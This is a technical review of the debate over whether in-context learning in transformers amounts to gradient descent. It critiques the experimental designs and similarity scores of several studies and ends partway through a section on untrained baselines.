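The factor $\eta/N$ in $P$ creates a different problem because $N$ changes with the number of demonstrations, while a pretrained model's weights are the same for every prompt. Shen and colleagues point out that nothing explains how the model would arrive at the right value, and that the entries of $P$ become infinite when there are no demonstrations.

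This is a defect for the linear layer. Suppose $P$ stays at 0.1, the right value for one demonstration, and the prompt repeats the demonstration $(2, 6)$. Each copy adds 0.8 to the implied weight. Five copies take it from 1 to 5, so the prediction for the input 2 rises from 2 to 10, when the correct answer is 6. The regression experiments mostly avoided this by using the same number of demonstrations in every prompt. Other earlier work on in-context regression avoided it by including the factor $1/n$ in its definition of linear attention, according to *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training* (2026).

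Pretrained language models use softmax, which already does most of the dividing. If the scores $s_i$ of $N$ tokens are small, then $e^{s_i}$ is about $1 + s_i$, and each attention weight is about $(1 + s_i)/N$. A second head with the opposite scores has weights of about $(1 - s_i)/N$. Subtracting its output from the first head's leaves

$$\frac{1 + s_i}{N} - \frac{1 - s_i}{N} = \frac{2 s_i}{N}$$

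This is the score divided by the number of tokens, with no change to the weights. Von Oswald and colleagues used the same approximation to explain why two softmax heads imitated gradient descent so much better than one. The infinity also disappears, because in a prompt without demonstrations the attention goes to the other tokens present.

The fit is still imperfect because softmax averages over all the tokens in the prompt. Longer sentences would mean smaller steps unless the heads attend to only a few tokens per demonstration, which some heads in pretrained models come close to doing. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters classify sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". Certain heads in the upper layers attend from the end of the query to the labels of demonstrations in the same class. One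 such head in Qwen3-4B gave these labels 18% of its attention when there were six and 19% when there were nine, so each label's share fell from about 3% to 2%.

Softmax alone does not guarantee such a stable total. Gao and Gao fitted a softmax formula to each head on prompts with 12 demonstrations. On prompts with 18, the formula overestimated the attention to matching labels in more than 90% of the heads. They cannot yet explain why the total stays fixed. But these heads do average over the demonstrations in practice, so the step-size objection to the linear construction applies only weakly to a pretrained model.

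### Weights that keep changing

Shen and colleagues compared versions of GPT-J saved between pretraining steps 310,000 and 380,000. They measured the average change in the key, query and value matrices, and tested each version with eight demonstrations on four classification datasets. The weights changed steadily, but in-context accuracy stayed nearly the same. They concluded that a whole family of weight settings can support in-context learning, so showing that it is equivalent to gradient descent for one setting is not enough.

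This conclusion is correct about the universal claim for pretrained models, but the drift is not evidence against gradient descent or any other fixed algorithm, because many different weights can carry out the same algorithm. The construction's output depends only on the products $P W_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and it stays the same if the first is multiplied by any nonzero number and the second is divided by that number. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) also describes parts of the attention matrices in a small regression model that training continues to update even though they do not affect the prediction. An average over all the weights in GPT-J combines changes like these with any that matter for in-context learning.

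Models can implement largely the same algorithm with differently arranged weights. Gao and Gao found largely the same computation in Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which different groups trained on different data, but it occurred in different heads and at different depths. In Qwen, two heads did much of the computation of the query's class, while the other two models spread it over many heads.

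Shen and colleagues also studied GPT-J too late in training to see how in-context learning develops, since the model could already do it at step 310,000. Gao and Gao examined earlier stages of training in OLMo-2, a family of models with public checkpoints. The models first learned to copy a repeated label and last learned to choose labels by the class of the sentence. The 1-billion-parameter model never acquired this last ability and never learned the task. Checkpoints from the period when an ability appears would be better for testing whether there is a gradient descent mechanism, because researchers could see whether the required structure forms at the same time.

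### What a fairer test would measure

A fairer test would look for the features of the construction that stay the same under rotation and rescaling. It would start with the heads whose removal impairs in-context learning, since most heads in a language model do other things. It would then find the directions in the hidden states that encode a demonstration's input and label, for instance by swapping one or the other and recording what changes.

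Within those directions, the product $W_K^\top W_Q$ should be symmetric, weight the input directions roughly equally, and not depend on the label. The product $P W_V$ should write a prediction minus a label. Both results need a comparison with random heads from the same layers and with an untrained model. The expected matrices also depend on the construction. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), for example, covers classification with softmax layers and uses tokens that are each an input multiplied by its label, so the matrices above would be the wrong ones to look for.

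As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published this full test on a pretrained language model, but two studies have run tests similar to parts of it.

In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of the product of the query and key matrices in every layer of many pretrained models, scoring how far its symmetric part outweighed its antisymmetric part. Random weights score about zero, and the toy construction would get the highest possible score. Models trained to fill in missing words from both sides, such as BERT, scored consistently higher than models trained to predict the next word, such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral. Saponati and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, because predicting missing words uses each pair of tokens in both directions, while predicting the next word uses it in only one.

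The models people use for in-context learning therefore look less like the construction. But Saponati and colleagues were not testing the gradient descent account. Also, a layer's score adds up all its heads, so one symmetric head among 32 would hardly affect it.

In the second study, Gao and Gao located the relevant heads and directions by swapping parts of prompts. In Qwen3-4B, the direction encoding the query's class was almost at right angles to the one encoding a demonstration's class (cosine 0.07). The heads that match the two must therefore read different directions through their query and key matrices, contrary to the construction's $W_K = W_Q$. This is evidence only against the literal construction, because a change of coordinates at the query's position could align the two directions.

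The values are more informative. When Gao and Gao swapped the labels in a prompt, the change affected the answer through the value vectors of the matching heads. Replacing a demonstration's sentence with one of the other class affected the answer through the keys, and hardly at all through the values. In the construction, the value is $W_0 x_i - y_i$, which depends on the sentence as well as the label unless $W_0$ is zero. Gao and Gao describe the mechanism as a lookup in a memory, with "no step that resembles a gradient update".

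However, a single gradient step that starts from $W_0 = 0$ is also a kind of lookup. Its prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\eta}{N} \sum_{i} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

which adds up the labels of the demonstrations and gives more weight to those whose inputs resemble the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this overlap for a single layer, and argue that the difference appears with depth. The labels stay the same in a lookup, whereas in gradient descent every later layer works with the error that remains after the earlier steps, like the 4.4 that replaced the 6 in the example.

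The decisive measurement is therefore whether the value vectors in later layers shrink as the model's predictions for the demonstrations improve. Gao and Gao did not set out to measure this, but they found heads in the last six layers of Qwen3-4B that turn the labels collected earlier into the answer. They also found a second group of heads, in and before those layers, that counteract the most recent label. This second group corrects for the order of the demonstrations, not for errors in predicting them. This evidence favours lookup, though only for sentence classification with two labels and at most 12 demonstrations.

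## Choosing the fine-tuned model for the comparison

Inspecting weights and attention heads requires only the pretrained model. Most other tests also need a copy of it, fine-tuned on the demonstrations, to stand for gradient descent. The whole-model claim does not specify how to fine-tune the copy, so experimenters have to decide which weights to train, on what loss, for how many steps and at what learning rate. Dai and colleagues, who reported that in-context learning resembles fine-tuning, and Shen and colleagues, who reported large differences, made nearly opposite choices:

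| | Dai and colleagues | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-type, 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters | LLaMA-7B |
| Datasets | SST2, SST5, MR, Subj, AGNews, CB | AGNews, CB, SST-2, RTE |
| Demonstrations | Up to 32 | 1, 2, 4 or 8 |
| Weights trained | Key and value matrices | Whole model, or the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer |
| Loss | Every token of the template | The label only |
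| Passes over the examples | 1, in prompt order, one SGD step per example | 200 |
| Learning rate | Best of 36 values on validation data | Four values, from 0.00001 to 0.0005 |
| Sets of demonstrations | Best of 7 random seeds | Average over 3 random seeds |
| An answer is correct if | The right label beats the other labels | The right label beats every other token |

In SST2, SST5 and MR, the model classifies film reviews by sentiment, with five grades in SST5. In Subj it separates subjective from objective sentences, and in AGNews it sorts news into four topics. In CB and RTE it judges whether a statement follows from a text. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have repeated either full design on a newer model.

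### Which weights to train

Demonstrations affect an attention head by giving it extra keys and values, so Dai and colleagues trained only the matrices that produce keys and values. Besides gradient descent, they listed three properties that in-context learning and fine-tuning share: both use the same examples, take them in the same order, and act on attention keys and values. Fine-tuning has these properties only because Dai and colleagues set it up that way. It is reasonable to test their account under favorable conditions, but these conditions build in some of the resemblance. A match under them doesn't show that in-context learning resembles ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights.

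Shen and colleagues took the whole-model claim in its plainest sense and trained the whole model. For the sub-model claim, they had to guess where the small model might be. The linear construction puts the small model's initial weights in the value matrix, and the experiments of Akyürek and colleagues pointed to the top layers. Shen and colleagues therefore trained the value matrix of one layer, picked at random from the last four of LLaMA's 32 layers. They repeated the test with a layer from the middle. Both versions differed from in-context learning about as much as the fully fine-tuned model did.

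This is weak evidence against the sub-model claim. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every subset of the weights. Even if the small model had to consist of whole key, query and value matrices, LLaMA-7B's 96 such matrices could be combined in about $8 \times 10^{28}$ ways. Shen and colleagues also used a different loss from the linear construction, in which a layer reduces the squared error of a small linear model. They backpropagated the language model's own loss through all the layers above the value matrix, so even in the right layer they would not have computed the construction's gradient.

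The result can change considerably depending on which weights are trained. Skianis and Likas fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 16 examples of adding seven to a number. Training all the weights with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, gave a mean accuracy of 67.4% over three random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points. A rank-one change to a single matrix gave 86.3%.

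### The loss and the prompt format

In the line "Sentence: The film is a delight. Sentiment: positive", Dai and colleagues counted the model's error at every token, so their copy also learned to predict "film" and "delight". Shen and colleagues counted only the error at "positive". The first choice reflects that a prompted model reads the whole line, and the second follows the formal accounts of gradient descent, which compute the loss on the label. Dai and colleagues trained for only one pass, and much of that training went to the wording of reviews, which probably held down their copy's accuracy. Training on the label alone concentrates on the task, but 200 passes over eight examples risk memorisation, and Shen and colleagues attribute their copy's poor results to overfitting.

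The template and the rule for marking answers also matter. Skianis and Likas found that when they reworded the query in a question-and-answer form, a model with a rank-one fine-tuned matrix fell from 88% to 48%, while the prompted model stayed at 89%. A study that tests only the training template would miss this difference.

When the correct label is "positive", Dai and colleagues give a model credit if it rates "positive" as more probable than "negative", even if its most probable next token is "The". Shen and colleagues would mark the same answer wrong, which may explain why their copy scored only 0.36 on RTE after training on eight examples. RTE has two labels, so guessing between them would normally score about 0.5, but a model can easily do worse if it often answers with something else.

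### Steps and learning rate

In a single pass, the learning rate largely determines how far the copy moves. In the earlier one-weight model, the weight starts at 1 and should reach 3. At 0.00016, the lowest rate that Dai and colleagues selected, one step moves the weight to 1.003 and the prediction from 2 to 2.005. At 0.2, their highest, the weight overshoots to 4.2 and the prediction becomes 8.4, when the correct answer is 6. Gradients in a transformer have a different scale, so these step sizes don't carry over, but the rates selected for the 1.3-billion-parameter model did span this range, a factor of 1,250.

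Dai and colleagues kept whichever learning rate gave the best validation accuracy on each dataset. For the smaller model on SST5, none of the 36 values beat zero-shot, so they searched more finely and settled on 0.00016. Accuracy rose from 39.3% to 39.5%, or about two more correct answers out of 1,101. The fine-tuned model that represented gradient descent on this dataset was therefore hardly more accurate than the zero-shot model. For the larger model on the same dataset, they selected 0.04, which is 250 times higher.

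Choosing the learning rate from 36 candidates by accuracy on hundreds of labelled examples is a problem for the whole-model claim. Prompting involves no such search, so if in-context learning is gradient descent, something in the forward pass has to set the step size. A rule that predicted the right learning rate from the prompt would be evidence for the gradient descent account. Choosing the rate by accuracy also makes a match more likely, because it moves the fine-tuned copy towards the correct answers, which the prompted model mostly gives too.

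Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment with three seeds, using the settings of Dai and colleagues, and left a search over learning rates to later work. They note that the learning rate can be used to manipulate the size of the update, so it can affect any similarity score that depends on that size.

Shen and colleagues trained for 200 passes to make sure the model converged. The learning rate usually matters less once training converges, but 200 full-batch steps are far more than the hand-built constructions allow. Those constructions take one step per layer, so a 32-layer model could take at most 32. Shen and colleagues also evaluated checkpoints after 20 passes in some tests, and these are closer to what a forward pass could do.

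Comparisons outside this debate have similar weaknesses. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (2024) used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices, with settings tuned on a single dataset. It acknowledges that methods designed for small datasets might close the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) says that the difficulty of choosing such settings from few examples is often overlooked.

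### How much the accuracies differ

These are the validation accuracies of the smaller model of Dai and colleagues, in per cent, with the learning rate they selected for each dataset:

| Dataset | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | In-context | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 70.5 | 73.9 | 92.7 | 0.0005 |
| SST5 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 0.00016 |
| MR | 65.9 | 73.0 | 89.0 | 0.003 |
| Subj | 72.6 | 77.8 | 90.0 | 0.003 |
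| AGNews | 46.3 | 65.3 | 79.2 | 0.2 |
| CB | 37.5 | 55.4 | 57.1 | 0.08 |

In-context learning was ahead in every row. With the larger model, it was ahead on five of the six datasets, while fine-tuning led on CB by 57.1% to 55.4%. The CB validation set has only 56 examples, so each gap on CB is a difference of one answer. Tuning on validation data makes all the figures except the zero-shot ones somewhat optimistic.

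The copy of LLaMA-7B that Shen and colleagues trained was also weak, but improved with more data:

| Dataset | 8 examples | 512 examples | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| RTE | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| AGNews | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| SST-2 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.26 |

Shen and colleagues take the need for so many more examples as another difference from in-context learning. The 0.72 figure is hard to interpret, because Deutch and colleagues list only 250 training examples for CB, and Shen and colleagues do not explain where the rest came from. They might have repeated examples or used another part of the dataset. In the second case, the result would depend on whether they kept the test examples separate.

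Fine-tuning on few examples need not give poor accuracy. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) compared it with in-context learning on OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They used ten random sets of 16 examples, the same for both methods. They fine-tuned for 40 passes at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the two methods had similar accuracy on test data of the same kind as the examples. However, in-context learning was not very accurate, and even the 30-billion-parameter model averaged only 61.7% on RTE with demonstrations in the prompt.

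Skianis and Likas, whose rank-one fine-tuning nearly matched in-context learning, got mean accuracies of 86.5% to 88.0% from three other fine-tuning methods. They chose the settings on 30 examples separate from the test set. On individual tasks, though, fine-tuning was sometimes much better than prompting and sometimes much worse. Fine-tuned models doubled numbers correctly about 99% of the time, compared with 81% for the prompted model, but named only about 88% of capitals correctly, compared with 97%.

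### What a match or a mismatch can show

A fine-tuned copy that gets 74% right on SST2 when the prompted model gets 93% has barely learned the task. Any internal differences between the two models may come from the copy's poor training, so the result rules out one fine-tuning recipe and gives little evidence about others.

A match can be misleading for the opposite reason. Dai and colleagues took the examples that the fine-tuned copy got right and the zero-shot model got wrong, and measured the share that the prompted model also got right. On SST2 this share was 91.8% for the smaller model. But the prompted model was right on 92.7% of all the sentences, so one would expect a large share from any accurate classifier. The measure also ignores sentences that the prompted model got right and the copy got wrong. The accuracies imply that there were at least 164 of these among the 872 sentences.

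Errors are a better test of whether two models are equivalent than correct answers, because two good models agree whenever both are right. The fine-tuned models of Skianis and Likas gave the same answer as the prompted model on 81% to 83% of test items. But when the prompted model was wrong, they gave the same wrong answer only 13% to 18% of the time. That may still be more than chance, since a wrong answer can be almost any word, though a model equivalent to the prompted one would repeat every error.

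Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026), in *The Alchemy of Thought*, avoided fine-tuning a language model by using much simpler classifiers for the comparison. They gave the same demonstrations to GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat as they used to train two classifiers. One was a logistic regression, to represent gradient descent, and the other was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which takes a majority vote among similar examples. The language models' answers were slightly closer to the nearest-neighbour classifier's. But the logistic regression used sentence vectors from another network, so it lacked what the language models had learned in pretraining. On SST-2 with ten demonstrations, it got 73% right, while the three language models got 90% to 93%. Narnoli and Surdeanu accept that in-context learning might be closer to a non-linear classifier trained by gradient descent.

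### Why no set of runs can refute "some form of gradient descent"

The phrase covers every choice of weights, loss, optimiser, batch size, learning rate and number of steps, and no experimenter can try them all. Researchers can also respond to a mismatch by changing the version of gradient descent. When Shen and colleagues objected that full-batch gradient descent ignores the order of examples, Deutch and colleagues answered that taking the examples one at a time easily removes the objection. They then found another mismatch, in how information moves between layers, and proposed a new variant of gradient descent to fix it.

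Repairs like these are legitimate if they lead to a definite procedure that can then fail on new data. Without that requirement, the claim is empty, since any sequence of weight changes is gradient descent on some loss. For example, in Shen and colleagues' results with a single demonstration, on each of the four datasets some fine-tuned variant came close to the accuracy of in-context learning, but it was not the same variant each time. Someone who picked the best variant after seeing the results could report a match on all four.

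Experiments can refute the claim that in-context learning follows a fully specified procedure, or that it has a property shared by a whole family of procedures, such as full-batch gradient descent's insensitivity to the order of examples. They can also show how much fine-tuned models differ from each other. Shen and colleagues found that most pairs of their checkpoints, trained at different learning rates or for different lengths of time, had little overlap in their most probable next tokens. A gap between a prompted model and one fine-tuned model means little unless it is larger than the gap between two reasonable fine-tuned models.

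### What a study should fix and report

- State whether the test is of the whole-model or the sub-model claim, which weights the fine-tuning changes, and why those.
- Give the tokens that count towards the loss, the optimiser, the batch size, the order of the examples and the total number of steps.
- Choose one procedure on some datasets and test it on others. If the learning rate has to change between datasets, list every value tried and use separate data to choose it.
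- Average over several random sets of demonstrations, and give the same sets to both methods.
- Say where all the examples came from and how many the dataset has.
- Use the same template and the same marking rule for both methods, and repeat the test with a second wording.
- Print the zero-shot, fine-tuned and in-context accuracies beside every similarity score, for each dataset separately.
- Add a comparison at equal accuracy, for instance with a copy trained on more examples, and label it as a different test, because the two models no longer learn from the same data.
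- Report agreement separately for the queries that the prompted model gets wrong.
- Measure how much two fine-tuned models differ when only the seed or the learning rate changes.

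## Scoring similarity inside the model

Once experimenters have a fine-tuned copy, they can compare it with the prompted model in detail. Dai and colleagues did this with four scores, one for the models' answers and three for their attention layers. These are the averages over their six datasets:

| Score | What it compares | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rec2FTP | Corrected answers | 85.56% | 89.39% | None |
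| SimAOU | Changes in attention outputs | 0.186 | 0.225 | 0.002 and −0.001 for random updates |
| SimAM | Attention to the query's own tokens | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Kendall | Ranking of the demonstration tokens | 0.193 | 0.214 | 0.000 for random weights |

These scores are the main experimental evidence for the whole-model claim. But the baselines are weak, and each score can be high for two processes that share little beyond responding to the same examples.

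### Agreement on corrected answers

Rec2FTP, short for "recall to fine-tuning prediction", is the share of the fine-tuned copy's corrections that the prompted model also makes:

$$\text{Rec2FTP} = \frac{N(\text{zero-shot wrong, fine-tuned right, prompted right})}{N(\text{zero-shot wrong, fine-tuned right})}$$

Dai and colleagues concluded from the averages that in-context learning covers most of the correct behaviour of fine-tuning. However, any accurate classifier would get a high score, so the score needs to be compared with a base rate, the prompted model's accuracy on all the queries that the model got wrong zero-shot. If it gets 90% of those right, it should also get about 90% of an arbitrary subset right.

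The paper does not give this base rate, but the published accuracies put limits on it. On SST2, the smaller model got 257 of the 872 queries wrong zero-shot and 64 wrong with demonstrations. If all 64 errors were among the 257, the prompted model was right on 193 of them, or 75%. If none were, it was right on all of them. The same arithmetic for the other datasets gives these ranges for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, in per cent:

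| Dataset | Rec2FTP | Prompted accuracy, all queries | Prompted accuracy, queries wrong zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 91.84 | 92.7 | 75 to 100 |
| SST5 | 66.67 | 45.0 | 9 to 74 |
| MR | 97.08 | 89.0 | 68 to 100 |
| Subj | 87.17 | 90.0 | 64 to 100 |
| AGNews | 83.08 | 79.2 | 61 to 100 |
| CB | 87.50 | 57.1 | 31 to 91 |

Every score falls inside its range, so the published figures do not prove that the agreement exceeds the base rate. On SST2 and Subj, the score is below the prompted model's overall accuracy.

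The result that best supports the account is SST5 with the larger model, where the score was 71.60% although the prompted model got only 46.5% of all queries right. For the base rate to be as high as the score, nearly all of the prompted model's correct answers would have had to be on queries that the model missed zero-shot, with fewer than ten on the 395 that it got right zero-shot. That is hard to believe, so the two methods probably did tend to correct the same queries. For the smaller model, the fine-tuned copy had only about two more correct answers than zero-shot, and the 66.67% could mean two queries out of three.

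Two methods can correct the same mistakes simply because both remove the same bias. Suppose a model answers "Positive" too often zero-shot. Most of its mistakes will be on negative reviews, and any method that removes the bias will correct those same reviews, whether it uses demonstrations, gradient steps or a hand-set adjustment to the label probabilities. On SST5, which has five labels, a model could easily fail to predict one or two of them often enough zero-shot.

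Another problem with CB is that its validation set has only 56 queries. The fine-tuned copy got 31 right, ten more than zero-shot, so the denominator of Rec2FTP must be between 10 and 31. A score of 87.5%, or seven eighths, is then possible only if the prompted model matched 14 of 16 corrections or 21 of 24. One different answer would move the score by four to six points. The larger model's 100% on CB comes from the same 56 queries.

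### The direction of the update

SimAOU, the "similarity of the attention output updates", compares update vectors, which are the changes in an internal vector relative to zero-shot. Dai and colleagues recorded the output of each attention layer $l$ at the last token of the query. They did this zero-shot ($h_{\text{ZSL}}$), with demonstrations ($h_{\text{ICL}}$) and after fine-tuning ($h_{\text{FT}}$), scaled each vector to a standard length, and computed

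$$\text{SimAOU}^{(l)} = \cos\!\left(h^{(l)}_{\text{ICL}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{ZSL}},\; h^{(l)}_{\text{FT}} - h^{(l)}_{\text{ZSL}}\right)$$

The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The reported score is the average over layers and queries.

According to the paper, in-context learning tends to change the attention outputs in the same direction as fine-tuning. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.186 are about 79 degrees apart, so "the same direction" overstates the similarity. The comparison with random updates also makes the figure look more impressive than it is. In a space with 2,000 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically within about 0.02 of zero, so almost anything the two updates share will raise their cosine above the baseline.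 In-context learning and fine-tuning use the same examples in the same template, and both make the model better at the same task.

The score also varied with the fine-tuning settings. On SST5 it was 0.080 for the smaller model, whose copy was fine-tuned at a learning rate of 0.00016, and 0.323 for the larger model, whose copy was fine-tuned at 0.04. The models differ in other ways too, but the smaller model's settings left its copy almost unchanged, while the larger model's settings made its copy noticeably better.

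### How scaling the vectors creates agreement

Deutch and colleagues found that SimAOU can give a positive score to two unrelated updates, because its formula scales the vectors to a standard length before subtracting them.

Let $z$ be the zero-shot output, with length 1. Suppose the demonstrations add a random vector $r$ to it and fine-tuning adds another random vector $r'$. In a space with many dimensions, $r$, $r'$ and $z$ are almost at right angles to each other. Suppose also that both additions make the output $s$ times as long. After scaling, the two updates are

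$$u = \frac{z + r}{s} - z = \frac{r - (s-1)z}{s}, \qquad u' = \frac{r' - (s-1)z}{s}$$

Without the scaling, the subtraction would have removed $z$ completely and left $r$ and $r'$, whose cosine is zero. With it, both updates contain the same leftover, $-(s-1)z$. The dot product of the updates is therefore $(s-1)^2/s^2$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $r$ is $s^2 - 1$, so the squared length of each update is

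$$\frac{(s^2 - 1) + (s-1)^2}{s^2} = \frac{2s(s-1)}{s^2}$$

and dividing gives

$$\cos(u, u') = \frac{(s-1)^2}{2s(s-1)} = \frac{s-1}{2s}$$

Two unrelated updates that double the length of the output receive a score of 0.25, a case Deutch and colleagues worked out. Two unrelated updates that triple the length receive 0.33, and the score approaches 0.5 as the updates grow.

A three-dimensional example illustrates this. Take $z = (1, 0, 0)$, $r = (0, 1.73, 0)$ and $r' = (0, 0, 1.73)$. The sums $z + r$ and $z + r'$ both have length 2, so scaling them to length 1 gives $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$. Subtracting $z$ gives the updates $(-0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 0, 0.87)$, which both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.25, although the dot product of $r$ and $r'$ is 0. Scaling puts every output on the surface of a sphere. A straight line between two points on a sphere passes through the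 interior, so any two updates that start at the same point share an inward component.

By this formula, noise would produce the smaller model's average of 0.186 if it made the outputs 1.6 times as long, and the larger model's 0.225 if it made them 1.8 times as long. A score of about 0.2 is therefore not enough to rule out noise, though the published scores aren't necessarily noise, since real updates may lengthen the outputs by less. The random baseline didn't reveal this problem, probably because its random vectors were used directly as updates, so they never went through the scaling and don't have the leftover.

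When Deutch and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller model, the average over the six datasets was 0.187 with the scaling, almost exactly the original figure, and 0.102 without it. The largest drops were on AGNews, from 0.31 to 0.18, and on Subj, from 0.18 to 0.06.

Some agreement could remain for a related reason. In the first layer, softmax gives the demonstrations a share $\lambda$ of the attention and leaves less for the query's own tokens. The update from the demonstrations is therefore $\lambda(b_{\text{demo}} - b_{\text{zero-shot}})$, which subtracts part of the zero-shot output. If fine-tuning also shrinks that output, the two updates will partly agree even if they are otherwise unrelated. An experimenter can check for this by removing each update's component along $z$ and recomputing the cosine.

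### Attention to the query's own tokens

SimAM, the "similarity of the attention map", compares the scores that the last token of the query gives to the other tokens of the query. For each attention head $h$ in layer $l$, Dai and colleagues took the scores before the softmax, left out the demonstration tokens (which the fine-tuned model never sees), and compared the prompted model with the same model before and after fine-tuning:

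$$\text{SimAM}_{\text{before}} = \cos\!\left(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}},\, m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}}\right), \qquad \text{SimAM}_{\text{after}} = \cos\!\left(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}},\, m^{(l,h)}_{\text{FT}}\right)$$

They took a rise from before to after as evidence that in-context learning produces attention like that of a fine-tuned model:

| Dataset | 1.3B, before | 1.3B, after | 2.7B, before | 2.7B, after |
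|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 0.555 | 0.585 | 0.687 | 0.687 |
| SST5 | 0.391 | 0.404 | 0.380 | 0.492 |
| MR | 0.398 | 0.498 | 0.314 | 0.347 |
| Subj | 0.378 | 0.490 | 0.346 | 0.374 |
| AGNews | 0.152 | 0.496 | 0.172 | 0.485 |
| CB | 0.152 | 0.177 | 0.228 | 0.217 |
| Average | 0.338 | 0.442 | 0.355 | 0.434 |

More than three quarters of the final score is present before any fine-tuning. The AGNews dataset contributes 55% of the total gain in score for the smaller model and about two thirds for the larger one. Without AGNews, the average gain falls from 0.104 to 0.056 for the smaller model and from 0.079 to 0.032 for the larger one. The copies for AGNews had a learning rate of 0.2, the highest in the study, so fine-tuning had the most room to change them.

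Comparing raw attention maps hides the changes made by demonstrations and fine-tuning. Suppose a query has two tokens and a head gives them the scores $(10, 0)$ zero-shot. Demonstrations raise the second score to 1, and fine-tuning lowers it to −1. The cosine between $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ is still 0.98, because the unchanged 10 dominates both vectors. If fine-tuning instead raises the second score to 20, the cosine between $(10, 1)$ and $(10, 20)$ is only 0.53, even though fine-tuning now moves the score in the same direction as the demonstrations.

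Deutch and colleagues proposed comparing the changes instead:

$$\text{SimAM}_\Delta = \cos\!\left(m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ICL}} - m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}},\; m^{(l,h)}_{\text{FT}} - m^{(l,h)}_{\text{ZSL}}\right)$$

In the example, this gives −1 to the copy that moved the wrong way and 1 to the copy that overshot. A score should not depend on how far a copy moves, because the learning rate largely determines that distance. In practice, SimAM and SimAM-delta ranked ordinary fine-tuning and a layer-by-layer variant in opposite orders.

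On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning had an average SimAM-delta of 0.267, with scores ranging from 0.14 on MR to 0.50 on AGNews. AGNews also had a large gain on SimAM, and its high SimAM-delta makes it less likely that the gain was only an effect of the formula.

SimAM-delta can fall below 1 even when demonstrations and fine-tuning have the same effect on a head's attention. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of them leaves the attention unchanged. If demonstrations change the scores by $(0, 1)$ and fine-tuning changes them by $(5, 6)$, the head divides its attention among the query's tokens in the same way in both cases, but the cosine is 0.77. Subtracting the mean from each set of changes before taking the cosine would fix this.

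### The ranking of the demonstration tokens

The Kendall score measures how similarly in-context learning and fine-tuning rank the demonstration tokens by their influence on the query. For in-context learning, Dai and colleagues measured a token's influence by the attention it receives from the query's last token, summed over the heads in a layer.

A fine-tuned model has no demonstrations in its prompt, so it has no such attention weights. They constructed some from the dual form, which compares old and new inputs by their dot products. In the relaxed formula for attention, the weight matrix acts on the query vector, so they recorded the query vectors $q'_i$ of the training tokens during fine-tuning and used

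$$m_{\text{FT},\,i} = \sum_h q'^{(h)}_i \cdot q^{(h)}$$

where $q$ is the query vector of the last token in the query and the sum runs over the heads. They compared the rankings with the Kendall rank correlation coefficient,

$$\tau = \frac{P_c - P_d}{N(N-1)/2}$$

where $N$ is the number of training tokens, $P_c$ is the number of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $P_d$ is the number that they put in opposite orders. A coefficient of 0.193 means that the rankings agree on about 60% of the pairs, when chance would give 50%. The larger model's 0.214 corresponds to about 61%. For the smaller model, the scores ranged from 0.151 on SST5 to 0.274 on CB.

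$m_{\text{FT}}$ contains no gradient, loss or label. The dual form multiplies each dot product by an error signal, but the Kendall score leaves the error signals out. These experiments also trained only the key and value matrices, so fine-tuning could affect a query vector only by changing the hidden states it is computed from. Those hidden states barely change after one pass at a low learning rate. The pretrained model would therefore give nearly the same ranking without any fine-tuning.

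The score mostly compares two ways of measuring similarity between tokens in one model. Attention uses the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, and the constructed ranking uses the dot product of two query vectors. A modest correlation between them isn't surprising, especially in a prompt that repeats the same template for every demonstration. A head could produce some agreement just by treating "Sentiment:" differently from the words of a review.

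Other accounts of in-context learning also predict that attention goes to similar tokens. The kernel regression account, for example, treats in-context learning as a similarity-weighted average of the demonstrations' labels. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) measured the similarity of two texts by running the language model on each alone and comparing its predictions, then correlated this similarity with each head's attention to the demonstrations. The correlations were not high, but they were strongest in mostly the same heads that appeared responsible for in-context learning. Such heads could produce a positive Kendall score without performing a gradient step.

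Repeating the calculation with the pretrained model's query vectors would show how much of the score depends on fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues compared the score only with that of randomly generated attention weights.

### Models that cannot learn in context

A language model acquires in-context learning during pretraining, so a network with random weights doesn't have it. If such a network scores as high as a trained one, the score cannot be evidence of a learning algorithm that the trained model picked up. Deutch and colleagues tried this with two versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter model. One was entirely untrained, and the other kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output) and the layer normalisation, with random weights everywhere else. These are the averages over three seeds, with SimAOU computed without the scaling:

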